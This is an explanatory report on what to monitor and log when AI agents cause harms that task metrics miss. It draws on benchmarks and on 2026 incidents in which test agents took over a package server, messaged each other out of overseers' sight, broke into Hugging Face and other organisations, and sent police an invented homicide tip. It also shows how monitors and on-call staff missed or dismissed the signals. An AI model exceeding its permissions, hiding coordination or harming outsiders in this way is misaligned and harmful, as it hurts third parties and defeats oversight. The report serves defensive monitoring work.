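# Choosing what to monitor when an AI agent's harms do not show in its metrics

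## Why an agent can do harm while its dashboards stay normal

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, over many steps. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* gives processing insurance claims and managing stock levels as typical jobs. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and is answerable for what it does. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Because an agent acts as well as producing text, a run can leave behind changes that nobody asked for.

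Suppose a software company uses an agent for customer support. A customer named Reed asks to change his billing address. The agent updates Reed's account, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket, but it also enters Reed's address in the account of another customer, Reid, who has no open ticket. The agent had permission to edit both accounts, so the database accepted both changes and returned a success code each time. Reid's next invoice will go to Reed's address, but Reed is satisfied and the company counts the ticket as resolved.

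Whether the company notices depends on its telemetry, the data a running system produces about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, names three forms. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the share of requests that fail. A log is a timestamped message about an event. A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it. Operators choose some metrics to show on a dashboard and track over time to judge a service, such as error rate, response time and task completion. All three of these metrics look normal after Reed's ticket.

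### How operators usually watch a service

Current monitoring practice comes largely from web services. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's book on keeping large services running, recommends four "golden signals" to any team that can measure only four things. Latency is the time a request takes. Traffic is the demand on the system, such as requests per second. Errors are the requests that fail. Saturation is how full the system is, judged by its scarcest resource, such as memory. The stray write to Reid's account would not stand out in any of these signals, because it succeeds, adds only one request and a few milliseconds, and uses almost no capacity.

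Google counts as errors not only crashes but also responses that carry a success code and the wrong content, which, according to the chapter, only end-to-end tests of the system can catch. This broader definition is of limited help in Reed's case, because Reed did get the right content and the fault is in a record that Reed never requested.

Dashboards for agents add some metrics. IBM, which sells monitoring software, lists the amount of text the model processes (which affects running costs), response quality, response time, and drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data changes. It also recommends logging every command an agent sends to a tool. Those logs would include the write to Reid's account, but the headline metrics would not show it.

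Nobody can watch graphs all day, so operators set alert thresholds. They usually start from a service level objective, a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows a thousand failures in a million requests. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests calling an engineer when a service uses 2% of the month's budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. A single threshold can miss even plain errors. In one of Google's worked examples, the alert fires when errors arrive at 36 times the rate the budget can sustain. At 35 times that rate, a service uses the whole month's budget in 20.5 hours without setting off the alert. Error alerts would also miss the write to Reid's account, because no component recorded it as an error.

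Engineers distinguish this kind of monitoring from observability. According to O'Reilly's *How Debugging Practices Differ Between Observability and Monitoring*, traditional monitoring checks a system against known thresholds, so it works well only for faults that someone has seen before. Observability is the ability to investigate unforeseen faults by asking new questions of the data a system already emits. Jez Humble, a writer on software delivery quoted on the Changelog podcast, says monitoring is for "known unknowns" and observability is for "unknown unknowns". O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability* treats the two as complementary, and most operators need both.

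With good observability, an engineer at the support company could search for accounts that the agent edited last month while working on unrelated tickets, and would find Reid's. But someone has to think of running that search, and they have no particular reason to when every metric is normal. The company must also have kept the data. Google advises teams to consider removing any signal that no dashboard shows and no alert uses, to keep monitoring simple. An operator who applied this rule to an agent's records might well delete the account identifiers that the search needs.

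### What counts as a side effect

Here, a side effect is a change that an agent causes, that is not part of its task, and that its task metrics do not count. An affected party is anyone, such as Reid, who bears a side effect, whether or not they use the agent.

The condition "not part of its task" needs sharpening, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a precise version for one large class of cases. The paper introduces a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task its creators list the writes that the user has authorised, together with a small allowance for bookkeeping. A program then extracts every successful write from the record of the run and subtracts the authorised ones:

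collateral damage = writes the agent made − (writes the user authorised + bookkeeping writes)

The agent made four writes for Reed's ticket: Reed's address, the confirmation, the closure of the ticket, and Reid's address. Reed's request covers all of them except the edit to Reid's account, which can be identified without judging tone or intention.

This is a measure of authorisation rather than of harm, as the paper itself points out. An extra comment on a linked ticket falls outside the boundary and may do no damage at all. The measure also ignores reads, so an agent that queried another company's server until it slowed to a crawl would score zero, although it had plainly caused a side effect. (Definitions that compare the outcome with a baseline, such as what would have happened without the agent, can take in such cases.)

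Three other problems look similar but call for different remedies. One is task failure, in which the agent does not do what the user asked but may still report that it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls such a report "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund that is not in the database. On one suite of personal-app tasks, false success made up 75.8% of failures among the agent designs that explicitly signal completion. An operator can catch it by checking the record that the task should have changed. The same check on Reed's account would pass, and it would not cover Reid's account.

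A decline in quality is a trend over many runs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, classify drift as a technical component failure and look for it in rising errors on a fixed set of test cases. They classify unauthorised actions separately, as agentic conduct. The signs of these are an action that doesn't match the task's scope or an attempt to run a destructive command. An agent can overwrite Reid's record even when its answers are as good as ever.

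An attack involves an outsider who wants the harm, such as someone who plants hidden instructions in an email that the agent will read. Reed's request was harmless and no third party interfered, so security tools that search for hostile input would find nothing. However, a planted instruction could produce exactly the same edit to Reid's account, and a check on that account would catch the edit in either case.

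### Why the metric does not move

Laboratory tests show that a completion metric reveals little about side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* ran 11 models on all 201 tasks and found unauthorised writes in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the unambiguous tasks it was 4.1%, which is the fairer number for a case like Reed's. An operator who tracked only completion would have had no grounds for choosing between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, which reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

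Whether a dashboard shows an agent's harm depends on who bears the harm, how rare it is, when it appears, and what the metric counts as success.

**The harm falls on someone outside the measured system.** Service metrics are designed to measure what users experience. OpenTelemetry holds that a good indicator measures a service from its users' perspective, and Google tells engineers to ask whether the condition behind any new alert is visible to users. Customer ratings also leave out people who don't use the service. IBM illustrates agent observability with a retailer that starts investigating when its dashboard shows a spike in negative feedback about an agent. Reid never spoke to the agent and so can't rate it. Sometimes the affected party is not a customer at all. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run by laboratories as tests rather than customer deployments, in which agents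 went beyond their test environment and affected real systems. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised writes had effects visible outside the user's own workspace.

**The harm is too rare to shift an average.** Say the support agent handles 20,000 tickets a month and overwrites a stranger's record once in every 4,000. That makes five damaged records. Even if the company counted each one as an error, the error rate would rise by only 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of what a 99.9% target allows. Averages can hide ordinary faults too. Google notes that a service with a mean response time of 0.1 seconds may easily take five seconds on 1% of requests. With agents, the rare cases can also be the serious ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and combined several measures into one reliability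 score. They deliberately left safety out because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, which an average would hide. Pan and colleagues call mean task success the least informative form of evidence, since it hides both severity and the path the agent took. It seems right to treat frequency and severity as separate questions, because five wrong addresses and five deleted accounts would raise the error rate by the same amount.

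**The harm appears late.** Reid will learn of the problem when an invoice fails to arrive, perhaps weeks after the run. The longest alert window Google suggests is three days. The run will already have been counted as a success, and the complaint will probably reach the billing department with nothing to connect it to an agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes the same pattern for false success, which tends to go unnoticed until damage has built up downstream. The delay also makes the repair harder, because other people and programs keep using the wrong address in the meantime.

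**The harmful action can improve the metric.** If the ticketing system blocks Reed's ticket from closing while two similar accounts hold different addresses, the agent can get it closed by overwriting Reid's address. The harmful write then earns the mark for completion. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a real instance from its tests. A user wanted the contents of one file added to another by a script that could run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which destroyed the user's original. The merged file was correct, and the task passed.

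Chen and colleagues call this "harmful success" and built 150 coding tasks to test for it, each with one automatic test for the task and another for a specific harm. The four frontier agents they report on completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without triggering the harm. These rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers adjusted each task until a weaker agent did damage while succeeding, and kept the best examples. The results do show that capable agents can complete most tasks while often doing damage. This is the most awkward of the four causes for an operator, because pushing for a higher completion rate may produce more of the harm.

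By contrast, someone learns of a visible failure even when its cause is obscure. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces outages in which no single component fails with the example of a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. On-call engineers still got an alert, whereas Reid gets nothing comparable.

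### What a better signal has to do

Any alternative to the dashboard needs a monitor, which is a person, rule or model that reads telemetry and flags runs or actions. Four terms describe how well a monitor works.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a method flags. If ten runs damaged a stranger's record and the monitor flagged eight of them, its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. If the monitor flagged forty runs to catch those eight, its precision is 20%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time and can lower recall in practice. Google's team for Bigtable, a database service, once had so many alerts that it often missed the few about problems that affected users.

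The base rate is the share of all runs in which the harmful event occurs. When it is very low, even an accurate monitor will flag mostly harmless runs, because there are so many more of them. Benchmarks are little help in estimating the base rate, since their tasks are chosen to tempt agents into mistakes.

Detection delay is the time from a harmful action until someone responsible recognises it. Google uses the similar term "detection time" for how long an alert takes to go out, but an unread alert does not shorten the delay for Reid.

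No standard set of signals exists yet for this purpose. The US standards institute NIST held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature, and the resulting report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is a catalogue of gaps, barriers and open questions. Operators do have several kinds of evidence to choose from:

- incident reports, which record how people discovered past harms, though many of the best-documented cases come from AI laboratories' own tests and internal use;
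- action logs, which hold each step an agent took, with its inputs, tool calls, results, permissions and times;
- review of those logs by people or by other models;
- checks on the affected systems themselves, such as a search for accounts that changed without a ticket;
- anomaly detection, which picks out runs that differ from the usual pattern;
- comparison with a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent or without the change under scrutiny;
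- complaints, from users and from people like Reid who never used the agent at all.

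## How recent agent incidents were discovered

A detailed incident report shows how an incident was detected, as well as helping readers prevent a repeat. It gives the first trace the agent left, the first signal anyone noticed, who noticed it, what they decided, and how long detection took. The most detailed reports of 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the cases they describe arose in a customer deployment.

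### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the activity back to April in a technical report dated 26 August. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it without its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared server in its research network that supplies software libraries, so that agents could install software without access to the open internet. Much of the early evidence accumulated on that server.

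The first known trace is a file that an agent wrote there on 20 April. OpenAI lists no alert or sighting connected with it. On 8 May, an agent in a training run that could not open the source files for a spreadsheet task left another file. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a protein database posted a note to any other agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents posted with credentials that OpenAI had issued, so the server accepted each message as an ordinary write, much as the support company's database accepted the edit to Reid's account.

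An internal team first noticed the activity around 26 May, when it saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not stop the activity in response. A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a series of connection attempts that shows which machines and services on a network will answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had held administrator rights on the server since the previous day.

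They kept those rights for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the package service unavailable, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert. Staff responding to the outage found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account and unauthorised software add-ons. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, started a rebuilt server and reported the flaw to the software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet and started a new message board.

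The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Activity wound down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI began stopping runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July.

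Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights on the package service. Staff linked these to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but they had no reason yet to suspect a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, so they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

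This discovery came nine days after the first break-in, which is the detection delay for the intrusion. It came 69 days after the first message and 91 days after the first file, though the first file harmed nobody. For an operator, the most important figure may be the 55 days between 26 May, when a team at OpenAI first saw the message board, and 20 July.

The discovery depended partly on chance. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network set off the 19 July alert, but OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, discovery would have depended on Hugging Face tracing the server name to its owner. OpenAI's product dashboards would not have helped, since the company reports no effect on customer data or on the function or availability of its products.

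No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator can use completion data it already has to list the tasks that no run ever completes. Such a list would at least have shown where agents had the most reason to look for another way to complete them.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

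OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All the cases arose in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and models attacked real organisations while looking for the hidden text.

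On 23 July, Anthropic began reading transcripts, which are action logs that also contain the model's written reasoning. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic discovered them.

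The incidents caused real harm. In one case, the model mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, dated 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach further into a security company's infrastructure. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour. This was fast, but it did not alert Anthropic to the problem, because PyPI apparently did not know that the package came from a laboratory's test.

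In the remaining case of the three, the model failed to reach its fictional target and then scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet, even though the test was supposed to have no internet connection. A simple alert on any outbound traffic would have caught this. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

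The September assessment added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, about seven months after the intrusion, while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review. A far larger scan afterwards found no other cases as severe. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected.

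### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The agent's job was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page described the killing and had a form for witnesses. Anthropic's 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers this kind of behaviour but does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The police and the press identified the Philadelphia department.

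Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the agent said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the agent not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures unauthorised writes, and the tip would count as one only if someone had thought to leave forms off the list of permitted writes.

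The submission left traces in the police site's tip records and in Anthropic's test logs. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it and nobody had reason to ask where it came from. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local television station 6abc. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them nine days later, on 7 October, and that they then located the entry. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

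Anthropic judges that the cases it identified in the October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four intrusions. That seems fair for a tip that went to spam, but the same agent could have sent the same text through a form with a weaker filter, and the log entry would have gone unread for just as long.

### The cases side by side

The delays below are the operator's unless the table names someone else, and they leave out earlier traces that hurt nobody.

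| Case | First trace | First signal noticed, and by whom | Decision | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package service, from 26 June | File on the server, 20 April | Message board and forbidden internet access, by an internal team around 26 May; port-sweep alert, by on-call staff on 27 June | Let the run continue | 9 days, ending with the outage |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The same server | Break-in, by Hugging Face, public on 16 July; access alert, by OpenAI's responders on 19 July | Stop the runs; compare evidence with Hugging Face | 9 days for OpenAI, at most 5 for Hugging Face |
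| Three intrusions from Anthropic's tests, the earliest in April | Transcripts of the runs | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, by Anthropic | Search transcripts; stop cybersecurity tests | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Fourth intrusion from Anthropic's tests, January | Transcripts of the runs | A set of unsearched transcripts, by Anthropic in August | Search them, then widen the search | About 7 months |
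| False tip to the Philadelphia police, 18 July | Police tip records and Anthropic's test logs | Log entry, by Anthropic on 28 September | Notify the police on 7 October | 72 days |

No user complained and no task metric fell in any of these cases. The intrusion at Hugging Face was discovered sooner than any other except the takeover that ended in an outage. It was also the only one whose victim is known to have noticed first. Outsiders who notice something odd may have reasons to keep quiet. Several discoveries depended on an earlier disclosure or an outside review. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found three intrusions in a day, which suggests that when another company reports an incident, an operator should search its own logs for the same pattern.

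### Loud failures and quiet ones

People immediately noticed when an agent deleted a database at the company PocketOS in April 2026, and when the victim of another agent incident lost 48,000 files in September 2026. Missing data interrupts anyone who needs it, and if that person also started the agent, the cause is easy to identify. The Philadelphia tip interrupted no one, and as far as anyone has reported, no one was interrupted when Anthropic's models collected credentials, since a copied password still works for its owner.

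How noticeable a failure is depends on who is observing it. Hugging Face knew within days that it had an intruder, while OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, was asking whether its own data was safe. How noticeable a failure is also has little to do with its severity. Losing a database may disrupt a company for a week, but an intruder with administrator rights can do far more harm and may leave every service running.

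Agents had controlled the package service for more than a week before the outage of 4 July, and responders learned of it only because the server went down. If the agents had sent less traffic, they would probably have kept control for longer. The outage also drew attention to the part of the problem that had caused it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the server and restored the service, but it did not ask why agents were writing to each other. The second message board appeared two days after the rebuild.

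### Missing signals and dismissed ones

A harm can go undetected because no signal reached anyone or because someone saw a signal and decided it did not matter. The operator needs more monitoring if signals never arrive, but more alerts may make matters worse if staff already dismiss the ones they get.

The Philadelphia tip seems to belong to the first group. Anthropic had the record, but there is no sign that anyone read it before 28 September. The four intrusions probably belong there too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. A sample of one run in ten would miss a given harmful run nine times out of ten, however good the reviewer.

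In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for the second time whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. Casar says Anthropic's first reply did not address the question. Without an answer, outsiders can't rule out that someone saw a warning and did not act on it.

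OpenAI's case falls into the second group. The company had evidence on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, but the people involved each saw only part of it. A team saw odd messages and internet access, on-call staff saw a port sweep, and the July responders saw a compromised server. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The decision of 27 June to let the run continue looks worst in retrospect, but it is understandable. ExploitGym tests hacking ability, and a port sweep is a normal step in hacking, so once responders had traced the sweep to the test, they had an innocent-sounding explanation for it. They needed to ask whether the sweep had stayed inside the test's boundaries, and the use of the package service as a stepping stone indicated that it had not. It is harder to judge whether the staff were careless, because OpenAI has not published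 how many similar alerts they handled that month. If the tool had raised fifty harmless ones, letting this run continue would look like a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Anthropic describes a similar habit in its review of training tasks. Automated monitors flag faulty tasks, such as those a model can pass only by cheating, and human reviewers decide what to do about them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Software can also dismiss signals, as the police site's spam filter did. The filter correctly kept the tip from detectives, but it was not designed to identify the sender.

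OpenAI's remedies mostly concern decisions rather than monitoring. It plans severity levels that require staff to escalate certain behaviour, including unauthorised communication between agents, and clear rules on who may pause a run. It is also building a mechanism to end tests automatically if the staff it pages do not respond quickly, which would have made no difference on 27 June because staff did respond. OpenAI is adding monitoring too, and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though a page is useful only if the person who receives it treats it differently from the one in June.

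An easier measure would be to keep dismissed alerts on file, with the reason for each dismissal and the systems involved. The sighting in May and the alert in June both concerned agents using the same server as a message board. Someone with both entries on 5 July would have been more likely to see that the outage was part of something larger.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports cover only the incidents that somebody discovered. Suppose agents damage ten strangers' records, and six of the victims notice within a day but the other four never do. The reports will describe six incidents, all detected within a day. Operators most need to learn from the four missing incidents, because no existing signal revealed them.

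Even for known incidents, the reported delays are minimums, because investigators keep finding earlier activity. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the agents were on the internet eleven days before the alert of 19 July. The timeline also describes earlier episodes in May that OpenAI considers unconnected with the intrusion. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) carried a September Reuters report that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

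In *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz reported for Reuters that two months after its first disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to find out everything its agents had done. On 25 September, the company said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It would not say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people. By the start of October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised agent activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Only a few of those cases have a public timeline.

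Laboratories also choose what to publish. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes agents that hijacked a German wiki forum, which the public learned about from Reuters, not OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic withheld names and details because they could expose weaknesses in the victims' systems. That is a good reason, but it means readers cannot check how much a victim could have noticed.

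Independent review helps only in part. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information. Its handling of the incident was outside METR's scope, so METR did not test OpenAI's account of who saw what and when. METR also warns that its data left out a small fraction of the activity, and that it had so much to review that it had to rely heavily on AI agents that often make mistakes. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

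Early explanations can also be wrong. In July Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement because it had concluded that the models read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. An operator that chose what to monitor based only on the July report might have concentrated on network settings and ignored the agents' behaviour.

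Incident counts are weaker evidence than detailed cases. Cyera, which sells data security products, has compiled 188 cases. Its list can show the variety of things that go wrong, but it depends on what Cyera could find and chose to include, and Cyera benefits if the problem looks large. The list also can't give a base rate, because nobody knows how many runs the cases come from.

Anthropic's July review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs it covered. It found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would also give reviewers about 1,400 harmless runs to check. The true rate in those tests was somewhat different because the first search missed a set of transcripts, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

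In these tests, unlike in ordinary use, the agents behind the intrusions had instructions to attack something, and the laboratories had removed safeguards that would normally block such work. OpenAI estimates from experiments after the incident that its production instructions and software can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These reports are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that handles support tickets would cause harm, or what kind. The lapses in human oversight are probably more relevant to ordinary use. Any operator can leave a log unread for ten weeks, and any on-call engineer can trace an alert to a familiar agent and decide that the run need not stop.

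## What to record in action logs

Anthropic could find three intrusions in a day because it had kept the transcripts of its test runs. But an action log can still be useless if its entries are too hard to tell apart. For example, the support company's log might not show whether an edit was to Reid's account or Reed's.

### Traces, spans and shared identifiers

Agent logs are usually stored as traces, one for each run. Each step is recorded as a span, with a name, start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. For Reed's ticket, the top span covers the whole run, and there is a separate span below it for each call to the model or a tool, such as the search for a customer or the change of address. Software can later use the identifiers to rebuild the sequence and show which model call led to which edit.

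All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, which is far more useful when systems outside the agent's record it too. When the agent calls the customer database, it can send the identifier with the request, and the database can store it next to the change. Anyone looking into Reid's address could then go straight from the altered record to the step that altered it. Otherwise they would have to match the database's timestamps against the agent's log and hope that nothing else had edited the account at that moment. The web standard W3C Trace Context defines how to pass such identifiers between systems. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry has adopted it for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

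This works only if the receiving system stores the operator's identifiers, which an operator can't expect of a stranger's website. The agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, filled in a public web form. In such cases the operator's own log has to record the site's address, the time and the text the agent sent.

Spans show what an agent did, but not what it was supposed to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, including the task, the constraints, the available tools and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. The execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the final answer and any grading of it. Kirgis and colleagues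 write about benchmarks, but the division suits deployed agents equally well. They note that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct because they come from several places, and that an analyst needs the full instructions as well as the actions to tell whether an agent cheated. The same is true of Reid's account, where only someone who knows what Reed asked for can recognise the edit as a side effect.

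A model's written reasoning is part of the execution and worth recording. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because intent often appears there before any action does. But Anthropic had to withdraw a judgement it had based on such reasoning, so an operator should give more weight to the actions.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

Two teams can produce valid traces and still use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are meant to standardize those names, and one set covers generative AI, including agents. OpenTelemetry labels that set "Development", meaning it is unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved the set in June 2026 to its own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. The old page now carries a notice, *Moved*, that the project no longer maintains the conventions there.

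Changes to field names can break monitoring unnoticed. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions up to May, one of which replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search that uses the old name will miss new records without producing an error, and its empty results will look the same as having no problem. Two agents at one company may also use different versions, because OpenTelemetry tells existing logging software to keep its old names until someone opts in to the latest ones. Wang advises fixing on a version and testing what the software actually emits. A simple test is to plant a known harmless edit and check that the search finds it.

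OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for a tool's name, description and type, the ID of each tool call, and the type of any error. The call's arguments and results are optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded.

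In these texts, which predate the move, neither set has a field for which record a tool touched, whether the tool read or changed it, what it contained before, whether anyone can undo the change, whose credential the agent used or who approved the action. One existing field identifies a data source, such as a database or website, but not a row in it. Another gives a server address, but for the model's server rather than the place a tool sends data to. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs and neglect an auditor who wants to know who authorised an action and within what limits.

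Operators can fill these gaps with their own fields without waiting for the standard to change. The default settings are probably a bigger problem. OpenTelemetry advises that logging software should not capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, and it also treats tool arguments and results as optional. An operator that keeps these defaults will get a list of tool names and timings.

### An entry that would reveal the overwritten record

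The table shows the edit to Reid's account twice, first as default settings might log it and then with the fields that matter for side effects. All the values are invented.

| Field | Typical entry | Fuller entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:31 | 14:02:31 |
| Run | 7f3a91 | 7f3a91 |
| Step | `execute_tool update_customer` | `execute_tool update_customer` |
| Outcome | Success, 38 ms | Success, 38 ms |
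| Customer on the ticket | – | C-1042 (Reed) |
| Record touched | – | C-2291 (Reid) |
| Read or change | – | Change |
| Address before | – | 9 Mill Lane |
| Address after | – | 27 Harbour Street |
| Reversible | – | Yes, until the next invoice goes out |
| Credential | – | support-agent-03 |
| Approved by | – | Nobody; standing permission |
| Destination | – | Internal customer database |
| Versions | – | Agent 2.4, model build 0611, prompt 18 |

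The typical entry for Reid's account differs from the one for Reed's only in the time. In the fuller entry, the customer on the ticket doesn't match the record the agent edited, and a program can check for this mismatch on every edit. Capturing tool arguments alone wouldn't be enough, because the entry would include Reid's account number but nothing to show that it was the wrong one.

The **read or change** field records whether an action only reads data or changes something, which lets a reviewer set aside most of the steps in a typical support run. The tool's builder should set it, because a tool's name can mislead and the agent's description of an action may be wrong. Some tools can do both. A command line, for example, can list files or delete them, so it is safer to count every command as a change unless it matches a rule for harmless commands.

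Logging the state before and after each action lets the company restore the old address in Reid's record. It can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the action's arguments. In the *VeriHarm-Bench* case where an agent emptied a user's source file, a log of file sizes would have shown one file dropping to zero. Ideally the database returns the old value as part of the write, because if the agent's software reads it separately beforehand, someone else may change the record in between.

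**Reversibility.** Whether an action can be reversed is partly a judgement, and the answer can change with time. Restoring Reid's address on the day of the ticket fixes everything, but restoring it after an invoice with his name and purchases has reached Reed does not. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent. This field is most useful for deciding which entries a person should look at first.

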